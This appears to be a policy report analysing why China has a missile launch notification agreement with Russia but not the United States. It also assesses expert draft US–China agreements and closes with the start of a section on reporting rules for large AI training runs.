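Chinese officials have said a good deal about military openness in general, but they have given no detailed public reason for refusing the United States a launch notification agreement. Chinese scholars and foreign analysts have suggested more specific reasons, which concern the direction of Chinese tests, American intelligence gathering, the size of China's arsenal, trust, Taiwan, the behaviour of American forces near China, and the terms on offer. Several of these reasons could apply at once. A good explanation has to account for China's agreement with Russia, the lack of one with the United States, and the two occasions on which China warned the United States anyway.

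### Beijing's general position

The fullest recent official statement of China's position is the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which the State Council Information Office published in November 2025. It states that openness about nuclear weapons should build trust, take account of each country's security and be voluntary. The government considers openness about intentions more useful than openness about weapons, and calls its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, together with its defensive strategy, "the most practical measure of transparency".

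The white paper lists both the agreement with Russia and the 2024 Pacific notice as confidence-building measures. It then argues that no risk-reduction measure suits all the nuclear-weapon states, because their forces, policies and surroundings differ so much. It also condemns "the hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks. This almost certainly refers to the United States, which the paper elsewhere calls "a certain country".

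This position allows Beijing to accept a measure with Russia and decline the same one with the United States, but it doesn't explain which difference between the two countries matters. Rust (2025) wrote in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that more detail about China's arsenal "was never likely".

China has for years preferred to explain its intentions. Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, cite a 2020 speech by Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, that distinguished openness about "doctrine" from openness about "number". They also quote Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing, who called China "the world's most transparent country" about when it would use nuclear weapons. A launch notice fits neither of Fu's categories, because it reveals what the military is about to do with a particular weapon rather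 than its doctrine or warhead count.

### Which way the missiles fly

Alberque and colleagues point out that China does not normally test missiles eastwards, and that American tests over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory. The usual American target, Kwajalein, is more than 5,000 km short of the Chinese coast. On this view, China and the United States have had little reason to worry about each other's tests, while Russia worried about missiles rising on its side of China. The 2009 agreement is consistent with this view, since its missile rules cover only certain compass directions.

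The direction of launches better explains why Russia asked for an agreement than why China has not reached one with the United States. China must tell Russia about every space launch, including those that fly away from Russia. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China also notified both Russia and the United States before its Pacific missile test of September 2024. The agreement with Russia apparently did not cover that missile, which flew away from Russian territory.

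The shortest paths from Shanxi to Washington, D.C. and Los Angeles both cross Russia, though this is hard to see on a flat map. The first starts almost due north and the second roughly north-east. For China's land-based missiles, the directions that worry Moscow are largely the ones that lead to the American mainland, so a long northward test should interest both Russia and the United States.

In the Pacific tests, by contrast, the missiles flew well away from the American mainland, though not from all American territory. A missile fired from the South China Sea to the waters near Tuvalu, as in July 2026, starts out within about ten degrees of the direction of Guam, an American island with large military bases. Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, asked why China had not used the open ocean between itself and the United States. When a reporter raised this at a press conference, Chinese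 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian answered that China had already stated its position on the test (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 18, 2026*, 2026).

If the direction of China's tests were the main obstacle to an agreement with the United States, that obstacle should have shrunk once China began firing into the Pacific again. China did start warning Washington at that point, which supports this explanation, but it has not offered a standing agreement. Two tests in two years are too few to tell, but if China tested over the Pacific for a decade without making an agreement, direction would no longer be a plausible reason.

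### Helping American sensors

Some Chinese experts worry about cueing, the risk that a notice will tell a rival when and where to point its sensors. Li Bin, the Tsinghua professor who played down the agreement with Russia, wrote in 2003 that some kinds of openness "may facilitate hostile intelligence activities". He feared that a rival could find weaknesses in a nuclear force and design countermeasures. In interviews, Bondaz and colleagues found a general feeling in China that launch notices would give foreign powers more time to prepare for collecting intelligence on tests. Alberque and colleagues also suggest that this concern may help explain China's attitude to the United States.

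American satellites detect Chinese launches without notice, but the exhaust they detect shows only the powered part of the flight. Analysts need other instruments, such as radar ships and aircraft near the end of the flight, to learn how many objects the missile releases, whether some are decoys, and how the warhead behaves as it falls back through the atmosphere. A long-range missile flies for about half an hour, so a ship that sets out after the launch will arrive too late.

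China has a particular reason to keep this kind of information from the United States, because it would help engineers design missile interceptors. In its white paper, Beijing objects strongly to Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence system, and lists the ability to penetrate defences among the qualities it wants in its nuclear force.

*US-China Need a Missile Launch Notification Deal*, written for The Diplomat after an unofficial dialogue in 2014, argued that advance notice would help each country learn the characteristics of the other's missiles and so identify them better. It also acknowledged that the benefits would be unequal, because American sensors were much better than Chinese ones. American analysts might reasonably complain that the United States was giving away a lot for little in return, since it could already detect Chinese launches. Chinese analysts might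 reasonably reply that the United States would learn more from each notice.

How much a private launch notice would reveal depends on where the test takes place. Before a launch over the ocean, China already publishes notices to airmen and mariners that show roughly where a foreign government could send a ship to observe it. A private notice could add that the hazard is a missile and give a narrower time. For the many tests that stay inside China, the public warnings are likely to be less useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a private notice would reveal when to watch and listen. The published description of the 2023 American proposal did not limit it to tests over the ocean.

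The short warning in 2026 is consistent with a fear of cueing. Two hours' notice can be enough to alert a radar crew, but it leaves little time to move a ship. At 20 knots, a ship covers about 75 km in two hours and nearly 900 km in a day. But China might have had other reasons for waiting. Japan asked China to reconsider the launch as soon as it heard about it, and earlier notice would have left more time for such protests.

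China agreed to at least 24 hours' notice with Russia, which also has sensors and intelligence services. The concern that notice helps the other side cue its sensors therefore can't fully explain why China has no such agreement with the United States, unless Beijing thinks American collection is more dangerous. It has grounds to think so, given American missile defence and the chance of a war over Taiwan. China may also be reluctant to give Russia much time. Bondaz and colleagues mention in a footnote that China's implementation of the agreement has drawn questions because of its "very short period of notice". They don't say who raised the questions, so this is weak evidence, but it hints that China is wary of giving early notice even to a partner.

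The fear of cueing would look much less important if China gave Washington several days' warning of the first flight of a new missile. It would also look less important if Chinese records showed that the missile forces had no objection to an agreement and that the foreign ministry had blocked it for other reasons.

### Protecting a smaller arsenal

China often says that it should not have to be as open as countries with many more nuclear weapons. In its 2026 report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the country's nuclear force was "nowhere near that of the United States or Russia". Rodgers and colleagues put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 six years earlier. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, counting retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

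A small nuclear force is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so it depends more on secrecy. China moves many of its missiles by road to make them hard to find. Alberque and colleagues report a concern that routine notices could reveal testing patterns or how these mobile missiles operate. Their sources include an unofficial dialogue that the Pacific Forum runs with a Chinese institute, and earlier work by co-author David Santoro on how China handles military crises. In such dialogues, Chinese participants have also argued that launch notification should be part of a wider arms control package that deals with the imbalance between arsenals.

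This explanation does not account for China's agreement with Russia. In 2009 China had far fewer warheads than it has now, and Russia had thousands. If being the weaker side made notification too dangerous, we would expect China to have refused Russia too. China also didn't wait for Russia to make deep cuts or for a wider package. The sentence about the force being "nowhere near" the others comes from a passage on why China will not join disarmament talks with Washington and Moscow. It is a better argument there, because talks about cutting arsenals would deal directly with the difference in numbers. A notice of one test does not reveal how many missiles China has or where it hides them.

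If China is secretive because its arsenal is weak, it should become more relaxed about notification as the arsenal grows. There are some signs of this. China has resumed ocean tests and warned other governments about them, and in September 2025 it showed its land, sea and air nuclear forces together at a parade for the first time. But Rodgers and colleagues see secrecy as a deliberate and lasting part of China's strategy, and note that Beijing has not said how many weapons it plans to build. If China reached rough parity and still refused, the gap in numbers would look more like a public justification than the real reason.

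A narrower version of the explanation is still plausible. China may think that only the United States could combine a first strike with missile defences good enough to stop China's few remaining weapons. China would then have a particular reason to hide the details of each missile's flight from Washington. But in that case the reason is mostly cueing, and the small arsenal matters because it makes the leaked information more dangerous.

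### Trust before transparency

In 2019 China's disarmament ambassador said that enough trust between countries and respect for each other's security concerns were a "necessary precondition for transparency." Some Chinese commentary on the 2009 agreement fits this view. According to Chinascope's summary, Wang Baofu, the National Defense University professor who praised the agreement in People's Daily, attributed the progress in China-Russia relations to strategic trust. By this reasoning, China exchanges launch notices with Russia but not the United States because it sees only Russia as a partner.

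Other countries have agreed to notify each other of launches without this kind of trust. The United States and the Soviet Union made their 1988 agreement while thousands of their warheads were aimed at each other. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and they notify each other partly because they are hostile. A country needs advance notice of a launch more when it thinks the other side might attack.

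China's own conduct only partly supports the view that launch notices express partnership, even if China means this as a description of its own policy and not a general law. Alberque and colleagues think Beijing signed with Russia partly because of lingering mistrust and the possibility of future rivalry. If notices mainly expressed partnership, Pakistan, which they describe as allied with China, would also be a natural recipient. But their list of China's commitments includes only one bilateral agreement on launches, the one with Russia. China and Pakistan may have a private arrangement, or they may not need one.

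China has also made nearly the opposite argument. When the United States proposed an agreement on incidents at sea modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet one, China objected that it implied a hostility that did not exist between the two countries. Yet China had accepted somewhat similar rules with Russia in 1994. A government that argues both that openness requires trust and that safety rules imply distrust could turn down almost any proposal, so it is hard to treat either argument as the real reason.

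China warned the United States of a missile launch in September 2024, two months after suspending arms control talks, so it did not need good relations to send a single notice. It may still need trust before accepting a duty to notify that would continue through the next crisis. A binding agreement between the two countries at a time of open hostility would be strong evidence against this.

### The missing agreement with India

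India is a useful comparison because it is a nuclear-armed rival of China but is far less powerful than the United States. China and India fought a border war in 1962 and had a deadly clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020. Alberque and colleagues found no agreement between the two countries on missile launches, accidental nuclear war or incidents at sea.

China and India have rules for warning each other about military activity other than missile launches. Under a 1996 agreement, each must notify the other of exercises near the disputed border that involve 5,000 troops or more, and of military aircraft flying within 10 km of the line that separates the two armies. A 2005 protocol set the notice period for exercises at 15 days. These rules didn't prevent the 2020 clash, but they show that China can accept a duty to notify a country it distrusts when their forces operate close together.

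Alberque and colleagues say China and India have no missile launch notification agreement because neither tests missiles towards the other. This is broadly right, though some Chinese missiles land in the Taklamakan desert, only several hundred kilometres from territory that India controls. China has a much larger arsenal than India, so the lack of an agreement between them is evidence against the idea that China refuses such agreements only because it is weaker. Taiwan and the behaviour of American ships also have nothing to do with the lack of an agreement with India.

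But two countries may lack an agreement because neither asked for one. The study reports that India has sought a hotline between senior military officers since 2012 and that China turned it down, partly because the two armed forces are organised differently. It reports no Indian request for launch notices. Evidence that India had asked for them and China had refused would make the comparison much stronger.

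### Talks as a lever over Taiwan

Chinese officials have openly tied arms control talks to Taiwan, most clearly when they suspended the talks in July 2024. In its 2025 report on China's military, quoted by Alberque and colleagues, the Pentagon described Beijing as using defence contacts more broadly "as a tool to punish or reward the United States". If that is right, launch notification is one of the things Beijing withholds because Washington wants it.

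China has stopped military talks with the United States when political relations worsened, regardless of what was on the agenda. It indefinitely postponed a regular defence dialogue in 2020, as tension over American support for Taiwan grew, and cut off military contacts altogether in 2022.

This explanation fits the long absence of an agreement less well. In 2015, relations were good enough for China and the United States to finish an annex on aircraft encounters, but they did not finish one on missiles. After Trump and Xi met in April 2017, the two governments set up new security talks and a direct channel between senior officers, but made no launch agreement. China also resisted Russia's request before 2009, even though Russia was not arming Taiwan.

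China's dislike of nuclear talks also goes back decades. In 1971, when China had only a few nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union proposed talks among the five nuclear powers, and China rejected the idea at once.

The two Pacific warnings also fit the theory poorly, because a government that wanted to withhold everything Washington valued would have withheld them. Perhaps China saw them as small favours that it could stop at any time, since cooperation gives leverage only if it can be both offered and withdrawn.

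The best test of whether Taiwan is the obstacle would be for the United States to stop selling it arms and see whether China then agreed to launch notification. Washington has shown no sign of trying this, and a smaller concession would be a weaker test. On the available evidence, the dispute over Taiwan explains why meetings stopped and started, but not what position China would take on launch notification in those meetings.

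### A safety net for American forces

Some analysts believe that China wants the United States to feel some danger. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast and to islands that it claims, and they may keep further away if American leaders fear that an accident could turn into a war. A good system for preventing accidents may make American commanders feel safer taking risks. Alberque and colleagues include this worry among the likely reasons that China has no launch agreement with the United States. They go further in their conclusions, writing that China still seeks to increase risk, especially in its dealings with the West, and believes that it can control escalation short of nuclear war.

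In its white paper, China's State Council Information Office criticizes countries that create crises while calling for lower nuclear risks, and says that preventing crises should come first. This is the closest China has come to an official explanation. It probably means that Washington should stop the activities that cause the danger before asking for rules to make them safer.

The argument explains China's conduct at sea well. In 2014 and 2015 China signed rules on encounters between ships and aircraft, then refused to apply them in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty. Safer encounters would help American patrols most in those waters.

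This argument is much weaker for launch notification. Advance notice of a Chinese missile test over the Pacific doesn't make an American destroyer captain bolder. Unannounced launches could also put Chinese leaders in more danger during a crisis, even if they help keep Washington nervous, because a frightened opponent might act first. As China improves its early warning, it also has more to gain from knowing which American launches are tests.

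China's willingness to use other safety measures doesn't fit well either. It has kept hotlines with Washington, though American calls have often gone unanswered, and in 2019 its military placed a call on the defence link for the first time. It also sent the two Pacific notices. All this could still fit the theory if China accepts only measures that it can switch off. But to establish the theory for launches, one would want a Chinese official or military document that connects launch notices with American boldness. The study cites no such document and offers its own judgment instead.

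### Terms that Russia accepted

The agreement with Russia requires relatively little of China. Notices stay secret, missile launches are covered only in certain directions, and China can withhold notice of some of those. Bondaz and colleagues call it the least ambitious of the bilateral agreements on launch notification. That is fair for missiles but a little harsh overall, since the agreement with Russia covers all space launches and the India–Pakistan agreement covers none. Beijing may have agreed because these terms removed most of what it disliked about notification.

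This would help explain why China was still refusing Russia in April 2008 but signed in October 2009, which most of the other explanations can't. In those eighteen months, Chinese missiles did not change direction, China's arsenal did not catch up with Russia's, and nothing obvious happened to make the two governments trust each other much more. But the terms could easily have changed during the negotiation. No drafts are public, so this is an inference, but it is hard to find a better explanation in the known record. The main alternative is that China simply made a political decision to please Moscow.

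Washington would find some of the same terms hard to match, mainly secrecy. An article in The Diplomat predicted that China would worry most about its notices reaching Japan, a close American ally. Russia has no comparable alliance with a country that China regards as a military threat. Washington has been willing to promise secrecy, since the 2014 memorandum between the US and Chinese defence ministries already bars either from passing on the other's notices without permission, but Beijing may not have believed the promise.

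The list of launch directions in the China-Russia agreement would also be hard to adapt for the United States. Russia shares a long border with China and could list the directions that mattered to it. The United States has forces and allies all around the western Pacific, and Chinese missiles would reach its mainland over the Arctic, so it would have little reason to accept a list that left out half of the possible directions.

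But China never argued about such details, at least in public. The American proposal of 2023 was apparently still open on most points, and Beijing gave no substantive answer. A government that objected only to particular terms could have proposed different ones. The terms therefore explain China's acceptance of the Russian agreement better than its silence towards Washington. If the United States offered China the text of the Russian agreement with only the names and directions changed, and China still refused to discuss it, the terms could not be the main obstacle.

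### Why China stays outside the Hague Code

China's refusal to join the Hague Code of Conduct is informative because the Code has no direct connection with Taiwan and would not require a treaty with the United States. The official explanation has always been brief. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation on Draft Resolution* (2005) agreed with the Code's aim of stopping the spread of missiles but said that "some of China's concerns had not been solved" during the drafting, without specifying those concerns. It added that the United Nations should play a full role.

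Bondaz and colleagues found only two official Chinese statements on the Code, from 2004 and 2011, but missed a third from 2005, which repeats the 2004 text almost word for word. China voted for United Nations resolutions supporting the Code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, then abstained on every one from 2010 to 2020 and never explained the change. In 2020, 176 countries voted in favour and only ten abstained, including China, Syria and Pakistan.

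Alberque and colleagues write that Chinese officials see the Code as the work of established missile powers that paid too little attention to developing countries with plans for space launches. The published statements support only this account's point about the United Nations. Bondaz and colleagues found a related worry, that the Code might become tied to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restricts missile exports and rejected China's application in 2004. Brazil and Indonesia share the worry and regard the Code as a cartel that keeps newcomers from launch technology.

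Other parts of the Code may bother China more than the launch notices. Members promise "maximum possible restraint", which would be uncomfortable for China during a large build-up. They also report yearly launch totals, which might be uncomfortable too. American officials estimated that China tested about 100 missiles in 2019 and 220 in 2020, and Bondaz and colleagues think official totals would draw attention to how many more missiles China was testing than any other country.

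Some of China's reluctance may come from lack of interest. The Code hardly appears in Chinese academic writing, and the main Chinese database of scholarly articles had no entry for it when the French study came out. Two researchers in Shanghai called it useless in 2013 because it was not binding and India (which joined in 2016) and Brazil were outside it.

The diplomatic argument has since grown sharper. The United States, Britain and France have used meetings of the five nuclear powers since 2009 to press China to join, according to Rodgers and colleagues. The day after the joint statement in Geneva in August 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a reply in which its spokesman Guo Jiakun said the statement was "driven solely by political motives" and showed hypocrisy and double standards. These complaints concern who was asking and why, and do not clarify China's original concerns.

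If China joined the Code, the American, Japanese and Indian governments would all receive its launch notices. Fear of telling them when and where to watch gives China a reason to stay out. But the Code's rules are loose enough that China could have joined and sent little more than it already publishes for pilots and sailors, so fear of giving away secrets can't fully explain its refusal. China also seems to dislike the expectation that members will give notice, and to prefer that each notice remain a favour.

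### Which explanations survive

The most convincing explanation combines the risk of cueing American sensors with the terms of the Russian agreement. China's armed forces have reason to keep the details of missile tests from the United States, which has the best sensors and is building defences against their missiles. The agreement with Russia limited what China had to reveal, let it leave some launches unannounced and kept its notices from American allies. Neither factor is enough alone, because Russia can also collect intelligence and Beijing has not tested whether Washington would accept similar terms.

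The direction of missile launches also matters, mainly because it explains Russia's persistence. Moscow kept asking a reluctant Beijing for notifications and eventually accepted a limited agreement. The United States has also kept asking, but its requests changed form from one administration to the next, and Beijing had less to gain from agreeing. American tests land far from China, and Beijing rarely gave good relations with Washington the priority it gave good relations with Moscow. Li Bin's remark that China would "pay no price" for signing with Russia may be closer to the truth than the official statements about trust.

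China's smaller arsenal does not separately explain why it notifies Russia but not the United States, because the gap with Russia was just as wide. Friendship does not explain it either. Trust is a better explanation if it means confidence that the other side won't use a notice against you, but that is hard to separate from the concern about cueing. Taiwan helps explain the timing of talks. The fear of encouraging American forces has the least evidence as an explanation for missile launches, though it may well shape China's conduct at sea.

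These explanations rest on a few cases and on what officials chose to say in public. The record doesn't show who in Beijing considered the American proposals, or whether the armed forces and the foreign ministry agreed about them. Senior officials may never have made a firm decision to refuse. Li Bin and the other scholars can report what Chinese experts think, but the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, does not publish its deliberations. Its papers from 2008 and 2009 might show why China changed its mind about notifying Russia.

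## What could a US–China agreement look like, and how much would it help?

Experts have drafted several launch notification agreements for the United States and China since 2014. None of the detailed drafts includes the two terms that probably made the 2009 agreement with Russia acceptable to Beijing: a limited list of launch directions and a right to keep some launches secret. Beijing would be more likely to accept an adapted version of the 2009 agreement, but that version would not cover many launches that could cause alarm in a crisis over Taiwan. Any of these agreements could help prevent a false alarm in peacetime, but would do little once the two countries were at war.

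### What the experts drafted

Nicholas Cosmas, Meicen Sun and John Warden outlined the earliest draft agreement in a 2014 article in The Diplomat. It covers ICBMs and SLBMs, as well as long-range conventional weapons and missile-defence interceptors. Notice of interceptor tests would appeal to China, because it fears that American defences could stop its missiles. They expected only a handful of launches a year, though they left an unofficial working group to define "long-range".

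They also suggested that the two governments start by reporting launches afterwards. This would be the easiest step for the Chinese military, since American ships couldn't use the reports to learn where to wait. But the reports would come too late to reassure anyone while a missile is in flight. Their most ambitious idea was to exchange telemetry from each test, which would give the United States the kind of flight data that China most wants to protect.

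*Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) sets out the most detailed design, an agreement between the United States, China and Russia. It is a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. Pranay Vaddi later became the White House official who was still hoping for China's answer in January 2024.

The draft agreement by Acton and colleagues requires notice of every space launch, and of any ballistic missile test planned to cover more than 500 km or climb above 500 km. The height condition includes missiles fired steeply to land nearby. The draft also covers gliders planned to travel more than 500 km or exceed 2 km per second. They think a glider test is more likely than a ballistic missile test to look like an attack, because a glider can change course after its rocket burns out. China's round-the-world test of 2021 would have required notice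 whether China called the vehicle a missile, a glider or a spacecraft.

The low threshold would mainly burden China. China tests far more ballistic missiles than the United States, so it would probably have to send many more notices of missile tests, even though some of its missiles fly less than 500 km. Alberque and colleagues suspect that China already worries about criticism of how often it tests.

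*Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* (Maloney, 2024), a Federation of American Scientists plan published after China's first Pacific notice, proposes an agreement that uses the 2,000 km threshold of the 2009 China–Russia agreement and leaves out space launches. Its more original advice is that Washington should keep notifying China of its own tests even if China doesn't reciprocate, and should keep the subject separate from any limit on China's arsenal. Continued notification would be an easy way to find out whether Beijing responds to example. Washington does not seem to have tried it, since its only known notice to China was in November 2024.

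| Design | Launches covered | Directions | Notice before launch | Exemptions | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 agreement, for comparison | Missiles with a range over 2,000 km; all space launches | Half the compass for missiles | 24 hours to 30 days | Probably two missile launches a year | Required, but not public |
| The Diplomat | ICBMs, SLBMs, long-range conventional weapons, interceptors | All | At least 24 hours | None proposed | The two militaries' notification mechanism |
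| Acton and colleagues | Missiles and gliders over 500 km; all space launches | All | At least 24 hours | None | Diplomatic channels, or preferably a dedicated link |
| Maloney | Ballistic missiles of 2,000 km or more | All | At least 24 hours | None | Not specified |

### Where the two countries could negotiate

Alberque and colleagues write more about the choice of forum than about the terms of an agreement. The British government funded their study, which may be why Britain has a leading role in several of their options.

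Their first choice is a bilateral agreement that builds on China's 2024 notice. The two presidents would declare that they want to prevent misunderstandings, and officials would then work out practical steps, perhaps including centres like those linking Washington and Moscow. The first step would be to revive the working group on crisis communications. This route needs the fewest governments to agree, but China has left a proposal for such an agreement unanswered since 2014.

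The study judged in May 2026 that a three-way agreement with Russia would almost certainly fail, because Russia insists that Britain and France join any nuclear talks involving more than two countries. In November, Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks with only China and the United States, so its objection may have weakened. There is still little to build on. Putin said that the three presidents' declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In August, Russia's foreign ministry had dismissed an appeal by 41 governments for 24 hours' notice as muddled and without legal basis, the news site Life.ru reported.

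Alberque and colleagues suggest building a P5 arrangement in steps, with the United States, Britain and France first exchanging launch notices among themselves and then using that exchange to press Russia and China to join. But the three Western states belong to the Hague Code and are already supposed to notify one another, so Beijing would see little that was new.

A regional agreement would offer China more than a bilateral one. Japan, South Korea and Australia may all acquire more missiles, and American forces may deploy missiles in other Asian countries, so China has a growing interest in knowing about tests near its coast. In return, China would notify several American allies, including Japan, of its own launches.

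Joining the Hague Code would require no new negotiation, and the Code's loose wording would let China decide how much to say and how early. But China would have to send its notices to 145 states and report yearly launch totals. The study also proposes asking Beijing how it would like to expand the Code, which might address China's complaint about the original drafting. The study's idea of adding cruise missiles with a range above 300 km would probably make membership less attractive to China.

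### The 2009 agreement with America in Russia's place

Replacing "Russia" with "the United States" in the 2009 text would produce an almost useless agreement. China would still notify only missiles fired to the west, north-west, north or north-east. It would have to announce an ICBM fired from Shanxi into the western desert, but neither of its recent Pacific tests. The United States would take on Russia's list of directions, which runs clockwise from north-east to south. It would not have to announce a Minuteman III fired from California to Kwajalein, which starts out almost due west. It would have to announce an SLBM fired from the Florida coast into the South Atlantic, which is of little concern to China.

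The agreement would work better with new lists of launch directions. China could announce launches to the north, north-east, east and south-east, and the United States could announce those to the north, north-west, west and south-west. China would have to announce tests like those of 2024 and 2026, along with any missile fired towards the Arctic on the shortest path to the American mainland. The United States would have to announce its tests from California. Each country would also announce all its space launches, which would be more work for the United States because American companies launch so many rockets. The notices would reveal little, though, since the United States already promises to share most of this information under the Hague Code.

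China would not have to give notice of westward tests over its own territory. American analysts would miss out on useful information, but the omission would matter little for preventing false alarms, because a missile flying from Shanxi towards Central Asia doesn't look like an attack on the United States.

The range threshold leaves a more serious gap, because China could test missiles able to reach Okinawa or Taiwan without telling Washington. Okinawa, which has the largest concentration of American bases in Japan, is less than 1,000 km from the Chinese coast, and Taiwan is much closer. Acton and colleagues chose a 500 km threshold partly because a short-range test near an ally, or towards one, could start an escalation. The adapted agreement would also not cover a glider or orbital weapon launched southwards unless China accepted that it was a space launch.

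### How the 1988 agreement has held under strain

The best evidence that such an agreement can survive hostility comes from the United States and Russia. Russia stopped carrying out New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That October, its foreign ministry said Russia was still notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The United States had also promised to continue its notifications.

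In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia warned the United States first, according to Alberque and colleagues, who cite a Ukrainian newspaper. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said afterwards that Russia had given the warning 30 minutes before launch and had not been obliged to give it. Russia probably had no obligation, because the 1988 agreement covers land-based missiles only if their range exceeds 5,500 km, and the Oreshnik is a land-based intermediate-range missile.

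The case is therefore weak evidence of compliance but good evidence that the channel is useful. American satellites would have seen a large missile rising from Russia during a war in which Washington was arming the other side, so Moscow had a strong interest in making sure nobody mistook it for the start of a nuclear attack. Moscow may also have wanted to draw attention to the weapon. Alberque and colleagues suggest further research into whether Russia uses launch notices to manipulate risk.

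The 1988 agreement probably remains in force, although New START expired on 5 February 2026. The State Department reported in April 2025 that the agreement was in force independently of New START, and the 1988 text has its own duration clause, with no end date. This position is more convincing than that of Acton and colleagues, who had written that the agreement was legally binding because New START incorporated it, which would leave its status in doubt.

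Less is known about whether the notices have continued. Three months after the treaty expired, Alberque and colleagues inferred that they had, because neither government had accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable, since a missing notice would be easy to detect and each side has been quick to accuse the other of breaking other agreements. But the notices are confidential, and the lack of accusations is weaker evidence than the public statements of 2023.

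A US–China agreement might not be as durable as the US–Russian one. Washington and Moscow had been exchanging notices for more than three decades before the war in Ukraine, through centres staffed around the clock. A new arrangement with China would lack that history, and Beijing has often cut military contacts during disputes. But China sent its 2024 notice while its arms control talks with Washington were suspended, so it may be able to treat launch notices separately.

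### What a notice would add

Launch notification could help the United States even though its satellites already detect Chinese launches, because a warning system can mistake a test for an attack. In 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched ballistic missiles in a test, and the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. Maloney, who describes the incident, cites an estimate that the system would allow only two minutes to judge whether an apparent attack was serious enough to advise the president on a response. Under the 1988 agreement, the Soviet Union would have had to announce all four launches at least a day in advance.

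China's need is growing for the same reason. It is building satellites and radars that can detect American missiles, and it plans to launch its own before they are hit, so it risks mistaking a test for an attack. Acton and colleagues add that even before a test launch, satellite images of crews preparing the missile could look like preparation for an attack and, in a crisis, might tempt the other side to strike first. A notice sent a day ahead can explain those preparations, but two hours may be too late.

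No one can say how often a notice would prevent a war, but the chance in any given year is presumably very small, since few false alarms over real launches are known and none led to war. The case for notification is that a message takes little effort and the war it might prevent could be disastrous. That case is strongest when tensions are high, because leaders are then more likely to assume the worst about an unclear signal.

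### Could a notice hide an attack?

An attacker could announce a test and then fire at a real target, a worry that also hangs over the India–Pakistan agreement.

A false notice would be poor cover for a large attack, because hundreds of missiles rising from many places would not match an announcement of one launch from one site. The danger is greater with a small first strike, such as a single missile aimed at a command centre or set to explode high above the other side's radars, which was the fear in Moscow in 1995. A false notice might then make the defenders hesitate for a minute or two.

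Precise terms reduce this danger. The Carnegie draft requires the sender to state the number of missiles, and it allows one notice to cover several launches only if the last is less than an hour after the first. An extra missile, or one flying towards the wrong area, would stand out. Radar crews would still have to track an announced missile until its path matched the notice.

### What happens in a war?

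A launch agreement written for tests would not help in a war between China and the United States over Taiwan, because neither country would announce its attacks. If China fired conventional missiles at American bases, American officers would have to judge from the flight paths and other intelligence whether any carried nuclear warheads.

An agreement could still help a nuclear power that was watching someone else's war, as the Oreshnik warning did. In 2014, Cosmas, Sun and Warden included missiles fired at a third party among the launches that each country might want to explain. An agreement might also matter in the weeks before a war. Acton and colleagues point out that China announced its missile tests in advance during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. This is weak evidence that China would privately notify the United States to reassure it, however, because the tests were meant to frighten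 Taiwan and announcing them served that purpose too.

### Would a weak agreement reward secrecy?

A limited agreement might let China claim credit for openness while keeping most of its tests secret. Its diplomats have already cited the 2024 warning to claim such credit. Other governments might also find it harder to press China to join the Hague Code if China could point to an arrangement with Washington.

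Acton and colleagues answer a related concern, that an agreement on launch notices would not lead to limits on China's arsenal. They argue that the United States would keep whatever leverage it has to ask for more, and China would remain free to refuse. The same reasoning applies to the pressure on China to join the Code. Many years of that pressure have also achieved little, since China remains outside the Code.

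Even a weak agreement would give Washington a rule to cite and a yearly meeting at which to complain, and it has neither now. The argument that an agreement would reward secrecy becomes stronger if the exemptions let China withhold notice of every important test. Two exemptions a year would be too many, because they would have let China withhold notice of both its recent flights over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

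### What Washington would have to give up

The adapted 2009 agreement meets more of China's known objections than any of the expert drafts. It would leave most inland tests secret, and the Chinese military has the most reason to fear cueing during those tests. Acton and colleagues argue that a notice would add little even for inland tests, because warning satellites watch continuously and aircraft can't get close without entering Chinese airspace. They may be right, but the Chinese military wouldn't have to accept their argument if the agreement left those tests out.

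If Beijing did not want a binding treaty, the two defence ministries could add the same terms as an annex to their voluntary 2014 memorandum. But better wording cannot settle the dispute over Taiwan, or persuade Beijing to accept a standing obligation to notify if it prefers to give each notice as a courtesy.

The United States would have to drop its request for notice of all strategic missile tests and accept that a few launches on the listed headings might also go unannounced. It could reasonably insist that no exemption apply over the open ocean. It would also have to notify China regularly of its own tests in the Pacific, which it does not do now, and stop presenting the agreement as a first step towards limits on China's forces.

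The hardest concession for the United States would be keeping notifications secret from its allies. American officers in Japan might know a day ahead that a Chinese missile would pass nearby and be forbidden to tell their hosts. A partial remedy would be to require public notices to airmen and mariners as well as private ones, as the India–Pakistan agreement does. If China had to publish clear warnings when it notified Washington, Japan would know which areas to avoid, though Beijing might still not tell it until the last minute that the hazard was a missile.

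## Who must be told about large AI training runs today?

No government appears to have promised to notify another government of large AI training runs. Existing rules require companies to report to regulators in the places where they do business. Only the European Union requires notice based on a run's size. The rules in China and in the American states mostly apply once a company releases a model or something goes wrong.

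### How large is a large run?

An AI model begins as a huge set of numbers. During a training run, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies.

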